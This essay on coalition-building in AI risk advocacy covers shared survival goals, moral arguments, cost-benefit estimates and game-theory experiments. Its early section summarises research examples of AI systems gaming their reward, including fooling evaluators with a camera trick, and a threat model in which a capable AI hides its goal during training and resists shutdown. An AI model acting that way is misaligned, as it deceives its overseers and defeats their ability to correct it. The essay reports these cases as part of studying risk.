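# Shared Goals and Coalition-Building in AI Risk Advocacy

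## Survival as a goal that people with different values share

People who campaign against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often look for allies who share neither their philosophy nor their politics. A Baptist pastor and a utilitarian philosopher may agree on very little about how people ought to live, but both need humanity to survive. Campaigners have tried to build coalitions on that common need, in which separate groups act together for a stated purpose, mainly in the United States and Britain and mainly since 2023.

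### What the advocates fear, and who they are

AI safety advocates campaign for measures against catastrophic AI risk, including the loss of human control over AI systems. They use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman (an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Elliott Thornley (an Oxford philosopher), outlines how AI training could lead to catastrophe. Developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to score higher. But it is extremely hard to express what people want as a score. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another used a camera trick to convince human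 evaluators that a robot hand was completing its task. Researchers also trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, but it kept running right after they moved the coin. Developers could shut such systems down and try again. A more capable system could learn that it will fail at its goal if switched off, which would give it reason to behave well in training and conceal that goal until it could defeat any human response. Competition adds to the danger because companies and countries in a race may skip precautions, and those that most underestimate the risk are the most likely to deploy first.

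Nobody can measure how likely this is. Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent over the next century, and that the median machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by Stein-Perlman and colleagues gave 5 per cent for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. They call these estimates the most speculative they use, and they note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has said 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The same article reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November 2026 that people may lose control of AI that improves itself.

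*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the movement's small beginnings to two research organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute began to work on the dangers only in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning, grew up around the two organisations, followed later by the effective altruists, who try to direct charity by evidence and calculation. Several of the founding ideas came from transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future and may not appeal to religious audiences. AI ethics researchers are a separate community and work mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation,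 though Campos and Schiff find a good deal of common ground between the two communities, for instance on privacy and independent auditing.

For most of this history, advocates tried to persuade people who already had influence. Campos and Schiff describe an elite-led project, close to the leading laboratories and a few large donors. They contrast it with the campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, whose organisers framed their subjects early on as social problems. Once chatbots had made AI widely known, advocates could reach a much larger audience, and they give several reasons for doing so. Devin Kim, president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, complains that AI development has had no "meaningful democratic input" and wants public pressure for regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican organiser who helped to build the Tea Party movement, told Shapira in *Can Republicans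 STOP AI Doom?* that technology companies are putting a lot of money into the White House, but that no amount of it will change public opinion much because Americans do not trust them.

Persuading people in power has also tended to produce non-binding promises. When six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, the commitments were voluntary, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that they went little further than what the firms had already promised. By then the advocates' allies had changed a great deal. Teachers, actors, Christian leaders and parents' groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. In November 2026 a consumer organisation and a child-safety group joined Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI in a lawsuit to stop the development of new models, according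 to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

### Why survival serves almost any goal

A person values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. After a snowfall, two neighbours may both want the council to clear their road, one to get to Mass and the other to get to the racetrack. Their final goals are unrelated, but the cleared road is an instrumental goal they share, so they can sign the same letter to the council without discussing religion or gambling.

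Advocates who appeal to survival make the same move with a much bigger road. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Almost every life plan, faith or political programme needs living people to carry it on.
2. Most of them also need those people to have some control over events. A union cannot bargain, and parents cannot bring up their children in a faith, if the decisions that matter have passed to machines that take no notice of them.
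3. An AI catastrophe of the kind advocates describe would kill people on a vast scale, or take that control away, or both.
4. So people who disagree about what is good each have a reason of their own to want to avoid one.

For most people, staying alive and keeping their children alive are also final goals. The argument is useful because it does not depend on this and so applies even to someone who values life only as a chance to serve God or the revolution.

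The general idea is best known from writing about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The same reasoning suggests that a pastor and a philosopher share an interest in survival, and it leads advocates to expect a capable AI to resist shutdown.

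The human version of this argument needs an extra step, because the reason Bostrom's agent has to preserve itself is not a reason to preserve anyone else. A person with purely private plans for the next ten years needs only ten years of personal safety, and what happens to humanity in 2100 makes no difference to those plans. The step from "I must survive" to "we must survive" works only because most human goals involve other people, such as grandchildren, a congregation, a nation or readers, and often these people are not yet born. A rational agent need not have such goals, but they are very common among people, which is enough for a coalition.

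Advocates rarely use the technical vocabulary in public. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls preventing rogue superintelligence a "common interest." It invites everyone who does not want humanity to go extinct to cooperate on that basis, whatever they think of AI art or military drones.

The argument gives people a reason but does not settle how strong that reason is. *Ethics of existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry by effective altruists, notes that a moral view can favour reducing existential risk without giving it priority. Someone who thinks existential risk is about as important as other global problems may sensibly work on one that is easier to solve, such as the welfare of farmed animals. They might well sign a petition against superintelligence, but they may not be willing to give up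 a weekend for the cause or put it ahead of another issue when they vote.

### Several moral routes to the same place

Besides self-interest, people can have moral reasons to protect humanity. In chapter 2 of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord sets out several moral foundations for doing so, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. He explained why he offered several in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Precipice*. Earlier discussions had relied on multiplying the chance of saving the future by the number of people in it, so that even a tiny chance of saving a future with 10^30 people outweighed almost anything else. Ord said that he had always found this "a bit like a trick", and that people from the humanities found it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions that way.

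The most obvious reason to prevent an existential catastrophe is the harm it would do to people alive now. It would almost certainly cut their lives short and make them witness the end of everything they cared about. That is ample reason even for someone who thinks that people who do not yet exist have no moral claims.

Another argument for survival appeals to the past. Ord borrows from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom conservatives often claim as a founder, the idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. People today have inherited what some 10,000 generations built up, and since they cannot repay the dead, they can only pass it on. A generation that let it perish would have failed both its ancestors and its children. Burke was thinking of a society, and Ord extends the partnership to the whole species. A nationalist does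 not have to accept that extension. A country cannot outlive its people, so a patriot who cares only about their own country has as much reason as Ord to want the inheritance passed on.

Religious stewardship, the belief that human beings hold the world in trust, leads to much the same duty. In the passage from his book *Morality* that appears as *Consider Sacrifice Now*, Rabbi Jonathan Sacks asks people to think about giving things up today for the benefit of future generations. His examples are cheap plastic goods and "cars for all", so a believer would have to extend the argument to AI, but the extension is a short one.

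Ord himself is most moved by the scale and quality of what humanity could still become. He also offers two less familiar arguments. One treats humanity as a single person and finds it reckless, because planning a few election cycles ahead is like a person planning a few hours ahead. The other is that Earth may hold the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case its loss would be a loss to the whole universe. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete. That matters less for a coalition than for a philosophy seminar, because a reader who doubts the case for the distant future can still support survival for the sake of their grandchildren or the dead.

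The different reasons for valuing survival do not always support the same judgments. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a far larger one between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. Somebody who counts only present lives will agree with the majority. In Ord's starker example, everybody disappears painlessly at the end of a natural lifespan and leaves no successors, so nobody alive is worse off, but the entire future is lost. The realistic disasters that AI safety advocates describe are bad on all of these views, which political philosophers would call an overlapping consensus. The differences matter again when allies have to decide how much to give up to prevent those disasters.

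### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley try to work out how much a government should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe without relying on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well deserves special weight in decisions today. They object that if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, as the best-known longtermist argument holds, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut Social Security and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. No democracy would keep such a policy, so they use cost-benefit analysis, as American agencies already do for road safety and pollution, and count only American lives.

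They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and get a total risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk stays constant. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

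Shulman and Thornley estimate that a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million Americans, that would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation bases the value of a statistical life on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At its lowest figure, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest standard rate, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about 80 per cent, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

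The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of a thousand. That seems a low bar, and on their own numbers the programme would break even at a little over 0.06 points.

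A larger difficulty for anyone who wants to use these figures in AI campaigning is that AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the bill, and most of the rest goes on biological defence. Many AI coalitions also ask for something different. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for instance, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The main drawback of a slowdown would be losing whatever good the delayed technology might have done, and Shulman and Thornley list forgone cures for disease among the burdens of very cautious regulation. A slowdown might still pass their test, since by the same arithmetic each full percentage point off the decade's risk is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. But their chapter does not make that calculation, so an advocate who cites it in support of a ban is claiming more than it shows.

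### People who do not put human survival first

The argument from survival applies to "almost" every set of values, but some people in important jobs hold values it doesn't cover. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a gathering of people who think that AIs could become morally superior to humans and that we should hand over the world to them, even if humans go extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". The disagreement has existed since at least 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at a birthday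 party for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) starts from that exchange.

Samuel thinks this is no longer a fringe opinion. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people hold it but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Both claims can be true. A coalition that wants votes loses very little by giving up these people's support, and it gains an opponent whom most voters find repellent. But one that hopes to bargain with AI laboratories may have to negotiate with some of them.

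The line between them and the advocates is also less clear than a slogan such as "pro-human" suggests. Ord uses "humanity" to include "our rightful heirs", and he allows that these might be digital beings if they could fulfil the potential that humans have. A Catholic ally is unlikely to accept that. Ord and the Catholic can still work together against machines that seize control uninvited, because neither would count those machines as heirs, but they would disagree about a replacement that humanity had chosen.

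People who put preventing suffering first are, in theory, harder to bring into a coalition built around survival. Shulman and Thornley mention in a footnote that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about making it likelier that future generations exist. On such a view, if the future holds enough misery, survival is not clearly a gain and might be a loss. In practice, these people still have reasons to join, because billions of violent deaths would involve a great deal of suffering and an uncontrolled superintelligence might cause more. They share the coalition's wish for human control over AI more than its wish for survival as such, so an appeal based only on extinction will not persuade them.

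Some religious believers disagree with advocates about a fact rather than a value, because they believe God will not permit human extinction. A believer who is certain of this has no reason to campaign against extinction. It is unclear how many believers reason this way, but Shapira gave the issue its own segment, "God's Plan and Human Extinction", in his interview with Steinhauser and his wife Randan, who recruit faith leaders to the cause. Someone who trusts that humanity will survive can still fear wars and plagues, even ones that kill five billion people, and faith in providence does not generally stop people from taking precautions such as wearing seat belts. Advocates can therefore talk to such an audience about mass death, or about children growing up under machines, without giving up anything essential.

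### Survival under whose rule?

People who all want humanity to survive may still care a great deal about who will be in charge afterwards. Ord counts permanent entrapment in a dystopia as an existential catastrophe, even though everyone in it might be alive. The declaration on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* demands that humans remain in control of AI and addresses the concentration of power under a separate heading. The separate heading is necessary because the directors of one company, or the leaders of one government, could command a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly. Humans would then be in control, but most of humanity would have no say.

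*Keep the Coalition Large* addresses this with the example of the Cold War. East and West each regarded the other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of danger from ideological defeat. This allowed them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation treaties while they continued to compete in other ways. The comparison is good but limited, because the direct line didn't bring either side closer to winning. A government that thinks it is ahead, and expects whoever builds superintelligence to win the contest for good, may see a halt as giving up its chance to win. Randan Steinhauser says she often hears Republicans answer that if America does not build it, China will. People who say this still care about human survival, but they would want China to stop too, and a Chinese official could set the same condition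 for America.

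## When a shared goal leads people to support the same measure

A shared goal leads people to support the same measure only if they also roughly agree about what it would do, or have some other reason to support it. For example, an advocate and a Republican worried about China might fear the same catastrophe but take opposite sides on a bill to pause AI development.

### A condition for support

A small formula, offered only as an illustration, keeps these things apart. Suppose a person thinks the chance of catastrophe is p0 if a measure fails and p1 if it passes. Let L be the loss the person would suffer in a catastrophe, and let c be the net cost of the measure to that person for all other reasons, such as lower profits, higher taxes or dislike of the politicians behind it. If the measure fails, the person's expected loss is p0 × L. If it passes, the expected loss is p1 × L, plus c. The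 person does better with the measure, and so supports it, when

(p0 − p1) × L > c

The cost c is negative when the measure brings the person benefits unrelated to catastrophe that outweigh its drawbacks.

Now take four parties with made-up numbers, and set L at 100 for all of them, so that they care equally about survival.

| | Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure | Safety benefit, (p0 − p1) × L | Other net cost, c | Position |
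|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 20% | 15% | 5 | 1 | Supports |
| Investor | 1% | 0.75% | 0.25 | 1 | Opposes |
| Union | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 | −2 | Supports |
| Security official | 5% | 6% | −1 | 0 | Opposes |

The advocate and the investor vote differently only because they disagree about how large the risk is. Both think the measure would remove a quarter of it, and the measure costs them the same. If the investor came to put the risk above 4 per cent, removing a quarter of it would be worth more than the cost, and he would change sides. So the best way to persuade him is to show him evidence that AI is dangerous. Speeches about how terrible extinction would be are much less useful, because he already gives it the same weight as the advocate does, and L would have to more than quadruple before he changed his mind.

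The security official thinks that a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless rival. She already rates the danger five times as high as the investor does, and alarming her further would strengthen her opposition. If she decided that the risk without a pause was 20 per cent, and still believed that a pause would raise it by a fifth, the pause would look four times as harmful to her as before. A different measure might win her over. She would support a pause that also bound the rival if she thought it would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 3.

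The union wants the job protection in the bill. It would support the bill even if it thought AI posed no risk, and would withdraw only if it came to believe that the bill raised the risk by two percentage points or more. This makes the union a very reliable ally, but only as long as legislators keep the job protection in the bill.

A shared goal is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for people to support the same measure. The investor and the official want to survive as much as the advocate does, but they oppose her bill. The union's vote does not depend on the goal of survival. People who are equally alarmed can disagree about remedies, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon do.

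Real people do not have such precise numbers, and L varies from person to person. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might set it at 10,000, and then even the investor's tiny estimates would justify the measure, since 0.25 per cent of 10,000 is 25. This is one way that people whose moral views all favour survival can still disagree about whether a measure is worthwhile. People also tend to judge what a measure will do partly by who proposes it, so the probabilities and c are not really independent. An investor who dislikes the advocate may include that dislike in c and also give her evidence less weight.

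### Why supporters may stay at home

The formula describes what people would like to happen, but not whether they will do anything about it. The advocate in the table gains 4 units if the measure passes, which is the safety benefit of 5 less the cost of 1. If a weekend of canvassing raises the chance of passage by one in a million, her expected gain from it is 0.000004 units, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Nearly anything else she could do with the two days is worth more to her. If the measure passes without her help, she gets the same protection, which economists call free-riding.

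But if she cares about other people and counts the same gain for each of 330 million Americans, her weekend is worth 1,320 units. So self-interest can explain why people sign a petition but seldom why they organise one. A coalition that appeals only to each member's wish to stay alive should expect many more people to support it than to volunteer.

Experimenters study the problem with a public goods game. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, used a standard version as a baseline. Four players each received 20 units a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to the person who gave it. If everyone gave everything, each player would end a round with 32 units instead of 20, but any one player could do even better by keeping their own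 units and sharing in what the others gave. Contributions fell over the rounds. In earlier experiments of this kind, most people had matched what others gave, so a few free-riders could reduce contributions even in a group that began willing to cooperate.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

The players in that game are trying to gain something, but AI safety advocates ask people to help prevent a loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) presents a game designed for that situation.

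Six players each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 by the end, an average of €20 each. If they reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If they missed it, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

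*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game, summarises the outcome. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 per cent only about half reached it.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. In a group where nobody pays, each player's €40 is worth an average of €36 when the risk of losing it is 10 per cent, €20 when the risk is 50 per cent, and €4 when the risk is 90 per cent. At the lowest risk, then, the players were right to keep their money, just as the investor in the table is right to oppose a bill that costs him more than it saves him. At 50 per cent, paying and keeping the money were worth the same on average.

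The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling for a coalition. Those players shared a goal and knew the same facts, and cooperation was worth five times as much to them as doing nothing. But contributing looks like a waste of money to a player who expects the others to fall short, and unnecessary to one who expects them to make up the difference. These expectations kept about half of the groups from reaching their goal.

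Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three of the six players give the maximum and the other three give nothing for the first three rounds. Everyone was then free to choose, but the players who had kept their money still gave much less than the others. Many more groups avoided disaster when players could announce how much they meant to give in total, because the richer players could promise to make up for their slow start and the poorer ones were willing to believe them. Unequal allies, such as a large foundation and a parents' group, might likewise benefit from agreeing early on who will pay for what.

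In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt about the game's prospects did better, including in culturally mixed groups. Free-riders ignored these messages. The improvement came from more generous players, who kept giving when their group had fallen behind. The study suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by trying to convert sceptics. An AI campaign could apply this to its volunteers, who are few and do most of the work, but not to winning votes, because a bill may need the sceptics' support.

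### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would make them safe, but nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before humans lost control of it, or how much safety research would be enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this matters. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. But if the group bought fewer than a threshold number, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

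With a known threshold of 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips and cost €6. A student who believed that the other nine would buy theirs was better off buying hers, because holding back would save her less than €6 and cost her €15. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. In another ten groups, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it.

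Groups did far worse when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number only after everyone had bought. Of 20 groups, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and it struck all four. On average, the 20 groups bought fewer than 80 chips, about half as many as the groups with a known threshold.

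Students who faced an uncertain threshold made higher proposals on average, about 167 chips against 150 among those who knew it, and pledged slightly more. But roughly four in five of them then bought less than they had pledged, while 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold bought at least what they had pledged.

The reason is the value of one more chip once a group has bought between 100 and 200. Another expensive chip costs the buyer €1. It lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her, and pays her the usual €0.05, so she gets back €0.20. The ten players together get back €2, so the group ought to keep buying, even though a member who thinks only of her own money ought to stop.

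So the trouble should disappear if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough, which at these prices means narrower than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one more chip can cut the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50, more than the chip costs. If it lies between 140 and 160, the chip cuts the risk by only five points, which is worth €0.75, less than the chip costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with both ranges. With the narrower range, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With the wider range, no group escaped.

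The 2014 article also gives results for a known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200, but these match the 2012 figures so closely that they appear to come from the same games, so they should not count as a second confirmation. A study by Hurlstone and colleagues is a better check. In it, 240 people in Australia played a game much like Milinski's, in groups of six over ten rounds, and players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if a disaster occurred. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30 per cent of groups collected $120, the average threshold.

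Two more sets of groups started with the wide range and then, halfway through, unexpectedly received a narrower one. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased contributions, and 70 per cent of groups collected at least $120. The increase in contributions was statistically significant, but the rise from 30 to 70 per cent was not, because each version had only ten groups. Even with the narrowest range, only two of the ten groups collected the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed their safety.

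Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson got a different result in games with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. In the main versions, each round had a 40 per cent chance of a check. If there was a check, a group that had given too little in that round lost all the money it had built up but kept playing. Players gave significantly more when the required amount varied between 50 and 70 units than when it stayed at 60, because they aimed for the top of the range. This suggests that uncertainty does less harm where disasters repeat. It does not contradict the other experiments, because the range was fairly narrow and people who had suffered one disaster could prepare for the next.

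AI could fit that description only in part. Governments might learn from smaller accidents to prepare for larger ones, but nobody could try again after extinction. People also don't always learn the right lesson from accidents. In the same experiment, groups that fell short of the required amount by a tenth or less cut their contributions sharply in the next round before raising them again.

Advocates spend much of their effort arguing over how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. The experiments suggest that uncertainty about how bad it would be may do little harm to cooperation. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than a fair share would have cost. Milinski's results at low risk are a better guide to what an investor will do if he suspects that there is no danger at all.

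Advocates could choose a threshold themselves, such as a limit on the computing power developers may use to train a system, but it will need penalties behind it. Climate negotiators did something similar in 2009 when they named 2°C as the limit of safe warming. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the threat of disaster deters free-riding. A line chosen by negotiators has no such effect unless people believe that something terrible happens just beyond it. The line may still be worth having, because an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than none, according to Hurlstone and colleagues. As an example of penalties, Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so that once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than it saved.

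The experiments also give a reason to discount voluntary promises. Students who faced an uncertain threshold pledged generously but contributed little, and the companies that signed the White House accord are just as free to do less than they promised.

### Boys at camp and a country in a pandemic

None of these players had a quarrel with each other before the game began, but coalition-builders often have to bring together groups that dislike each other. The classic study of how to do this took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues set two groups of boys, the Rattlers and the Eagles, against each other in a week-long tournament. Pollack Peacebuilding's *The Foundations of Intergroup Conflict Research* puts the number of boys at 22. According to the scientific video publisher JoVE, the tournament led to name-calling, fistfights and vandalism.

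The researchers then spent about a week trying to make peace between the groups. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, bringing the boys together or getting them to communicate helped far less than what Sherif called superordinate goals, which neither group could achieve alone. Hostility eased as the groups worked together on tasks such as starting a truck and pooling their money to see a film.

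Sherif's experiment is rather thin evidence. It had no comparison camp where the boys went without the shared tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the hostility would have faded anyway after the tournament. The same adults also arranged both the conflict and the tasks that were meant to end it. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014), which looks at the experiment from the participants' perspective, describes two former Rattlers who were 11 at the time and had never been to a summer camp before. Children in that position are likely to go along with whatever adults set up for them, unlike a trade union or the Southern Baptists.

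The tasks were also unusually easy to agree on. In terms of the formula, every boy could see that the truck would not start without help and that pulling together might start it, and pulling took little effort. No Eagle thought that starting the truck would put the Rattlers ahead. Robbers Cave therefore shows the effect of shared goals when people already agree on the remedy. It offers some hope that allies who agree on a measure will come to dislike each other less as they work on it, provided that each side needs the other, as when a bill cannot pass without votes from both parties.

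The COVID-19 pandemic is a less encouraging comparison. The virus threatened nearly everyone in the United States, and Democrats and Republicans alike wanted themselves and their families to survive it. They still divided, largely along party lines, over masks, business closures and later vaccines. People could disagree about every part of the formula. Some thought the danger to themselves was small, others doubted that masks reduced it, and a closure cost a restaurant owner far more than someone who could work from home. Party loyalty may not explain all of this, since Republicans more often lived in thinly populated places where the early danger was lower. But the parties did not unite behind the same precautions even though people could see the threat on the news every evening. Agreement may be harder to reach on an AI catastrophe, which most people know only from argument.

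Politicians who argued about closing schools did agree on some other measures in response to the same virus. In March 2020 the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to none. It sent cheques to households and lent money to businesses, so c was negative for many voters, as it is for the union in the table.

### From the laboratory to AI politics

Most of the evidence in this field comes from students playing for small sums of money. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) examined 165 studies of games about climate change in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Sixty-seven of the studies used a threshold like Milinski's, and more than half of the 165 had only students as players. Martin and colleagues think that threshold games fit treaty negotiations well and everyday behaviour much less well. They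 mention two studies in which people's generosity in a game poorly predicted whether they would pay for real carbon credits.

Martin and colleagues' concerns are about climate policy, but several apply to AI with little change. Players in most games cooperate by giving money to a common fund, whereas AI safety advocates mainly want companies to refrain from building something profitable. Martin and colleagues cite tentative evidence that groups find it harder to reach a target when players can also take from the fund. Allies in a real coalition also contribute in different ways. A church offers a hall and a congregation, a scientist offers testimony, and a union offers members who will call their senators. Each may fail to notice how much the others are doing, which matters if people give according to what they think others give, but nobody has tested this properly.

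More importantly, the games leave out most of what people disagree about in AI politics. The experimenters tell the players what a disaster will cost them and how contributions reduce the risk, and they check that everyone has understood. No player believes, as the security official does, that contributing makes disaster more likely. So the experiments are evidence about free-riding among people who accept the same account of the danger. They cannot show how to reach that agreement, and a campaign without it will fail for other reasons before free-riding becomes the main problem.

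Once a campaign has agreement, its task is easier in one respect than the games suggest. Players have to choose repeatedly whether to contribute, but a law can settle the matter once for everybody. A company willing to pause if its competitors do the same doesn't need to trust them if a regulator can shut down any company that continues. National law can solve much of the problem within a country, but it can't solve the version that governments face with each other.

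Getting the law passed still depends on voluntary work, and the games may overstate how much of it people will do. A campaign needs people's time at least as much as their money, and Martin and colleagues report an experiment by Schütze and Wichardt in which players who had to contribute effort instead of money gave less and free-rode more.

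## Asking allies to sign one demand or many

Most campaigns begin by asking people to sign a text, and the organisers have to decide whether it should make one demand or several that allies must endorse together. A longer list gives more people something they care about, but it also gives them more to object to. AI safety advocates have used both approaches since 2023.

### A sentence about extinction

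In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre at the time, told The New York Times that pushing for 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

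The sentence names a danger and compares it with others, but it contains no policy measure. Signatories did not have to decide who should act or what anyone should give up, so c in the earlier formula was close to zero. The three company heads signed and went on building the technology. The list of names was therefore poor evidence of what the signatories would support in a legislature. It did show researchers who privately worried about extinction that many others shared their worry, which was one of the organisers' stated aims.

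### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement is also one sentence long, but it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), hundreds of public figures signed, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. The laboratories had ignored a 2023 letter, also organised by the institute, that asked for a six-month pause in AI training.

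The 2023 sentence gave a reason for action without proposing a measure, whereas this one proposes a measure and lets signatories choose their own reason. A short preface mentions several, from unemployment and lost freedoms to extinction.

The two conditions make the prohibition easier to accept. People who think scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe can read it as a permanent ban, while people who expect scientists to solve the problem in ten years can read it as a delay. The condition about the public would keep superintelligence illegal as long as the public did not want it, even if every scientist were satisfied that it was safe. A union member who fears for her job can therefore sign without believing anything about extinction. This single demand thus includes a second one, for public consent, which appeals to a different set of people.

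The organisers did not specify which scientists would have to agree, how much of the public would have to, or who would decide whether either condition had been met. This does little harm while the campaign is still trying to get any prohibition at all. But anyone drafting a bill would have to settle these questions, and people who signed for different reasons would want different answers.

A prohibition would also stop the leading AI companies from pursuing the project they care about most, and their chief executives did not sign. By adding a measure, the organisers gave up the signatures that had made the 2023 statement so newsworthy.

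### The case against packaging

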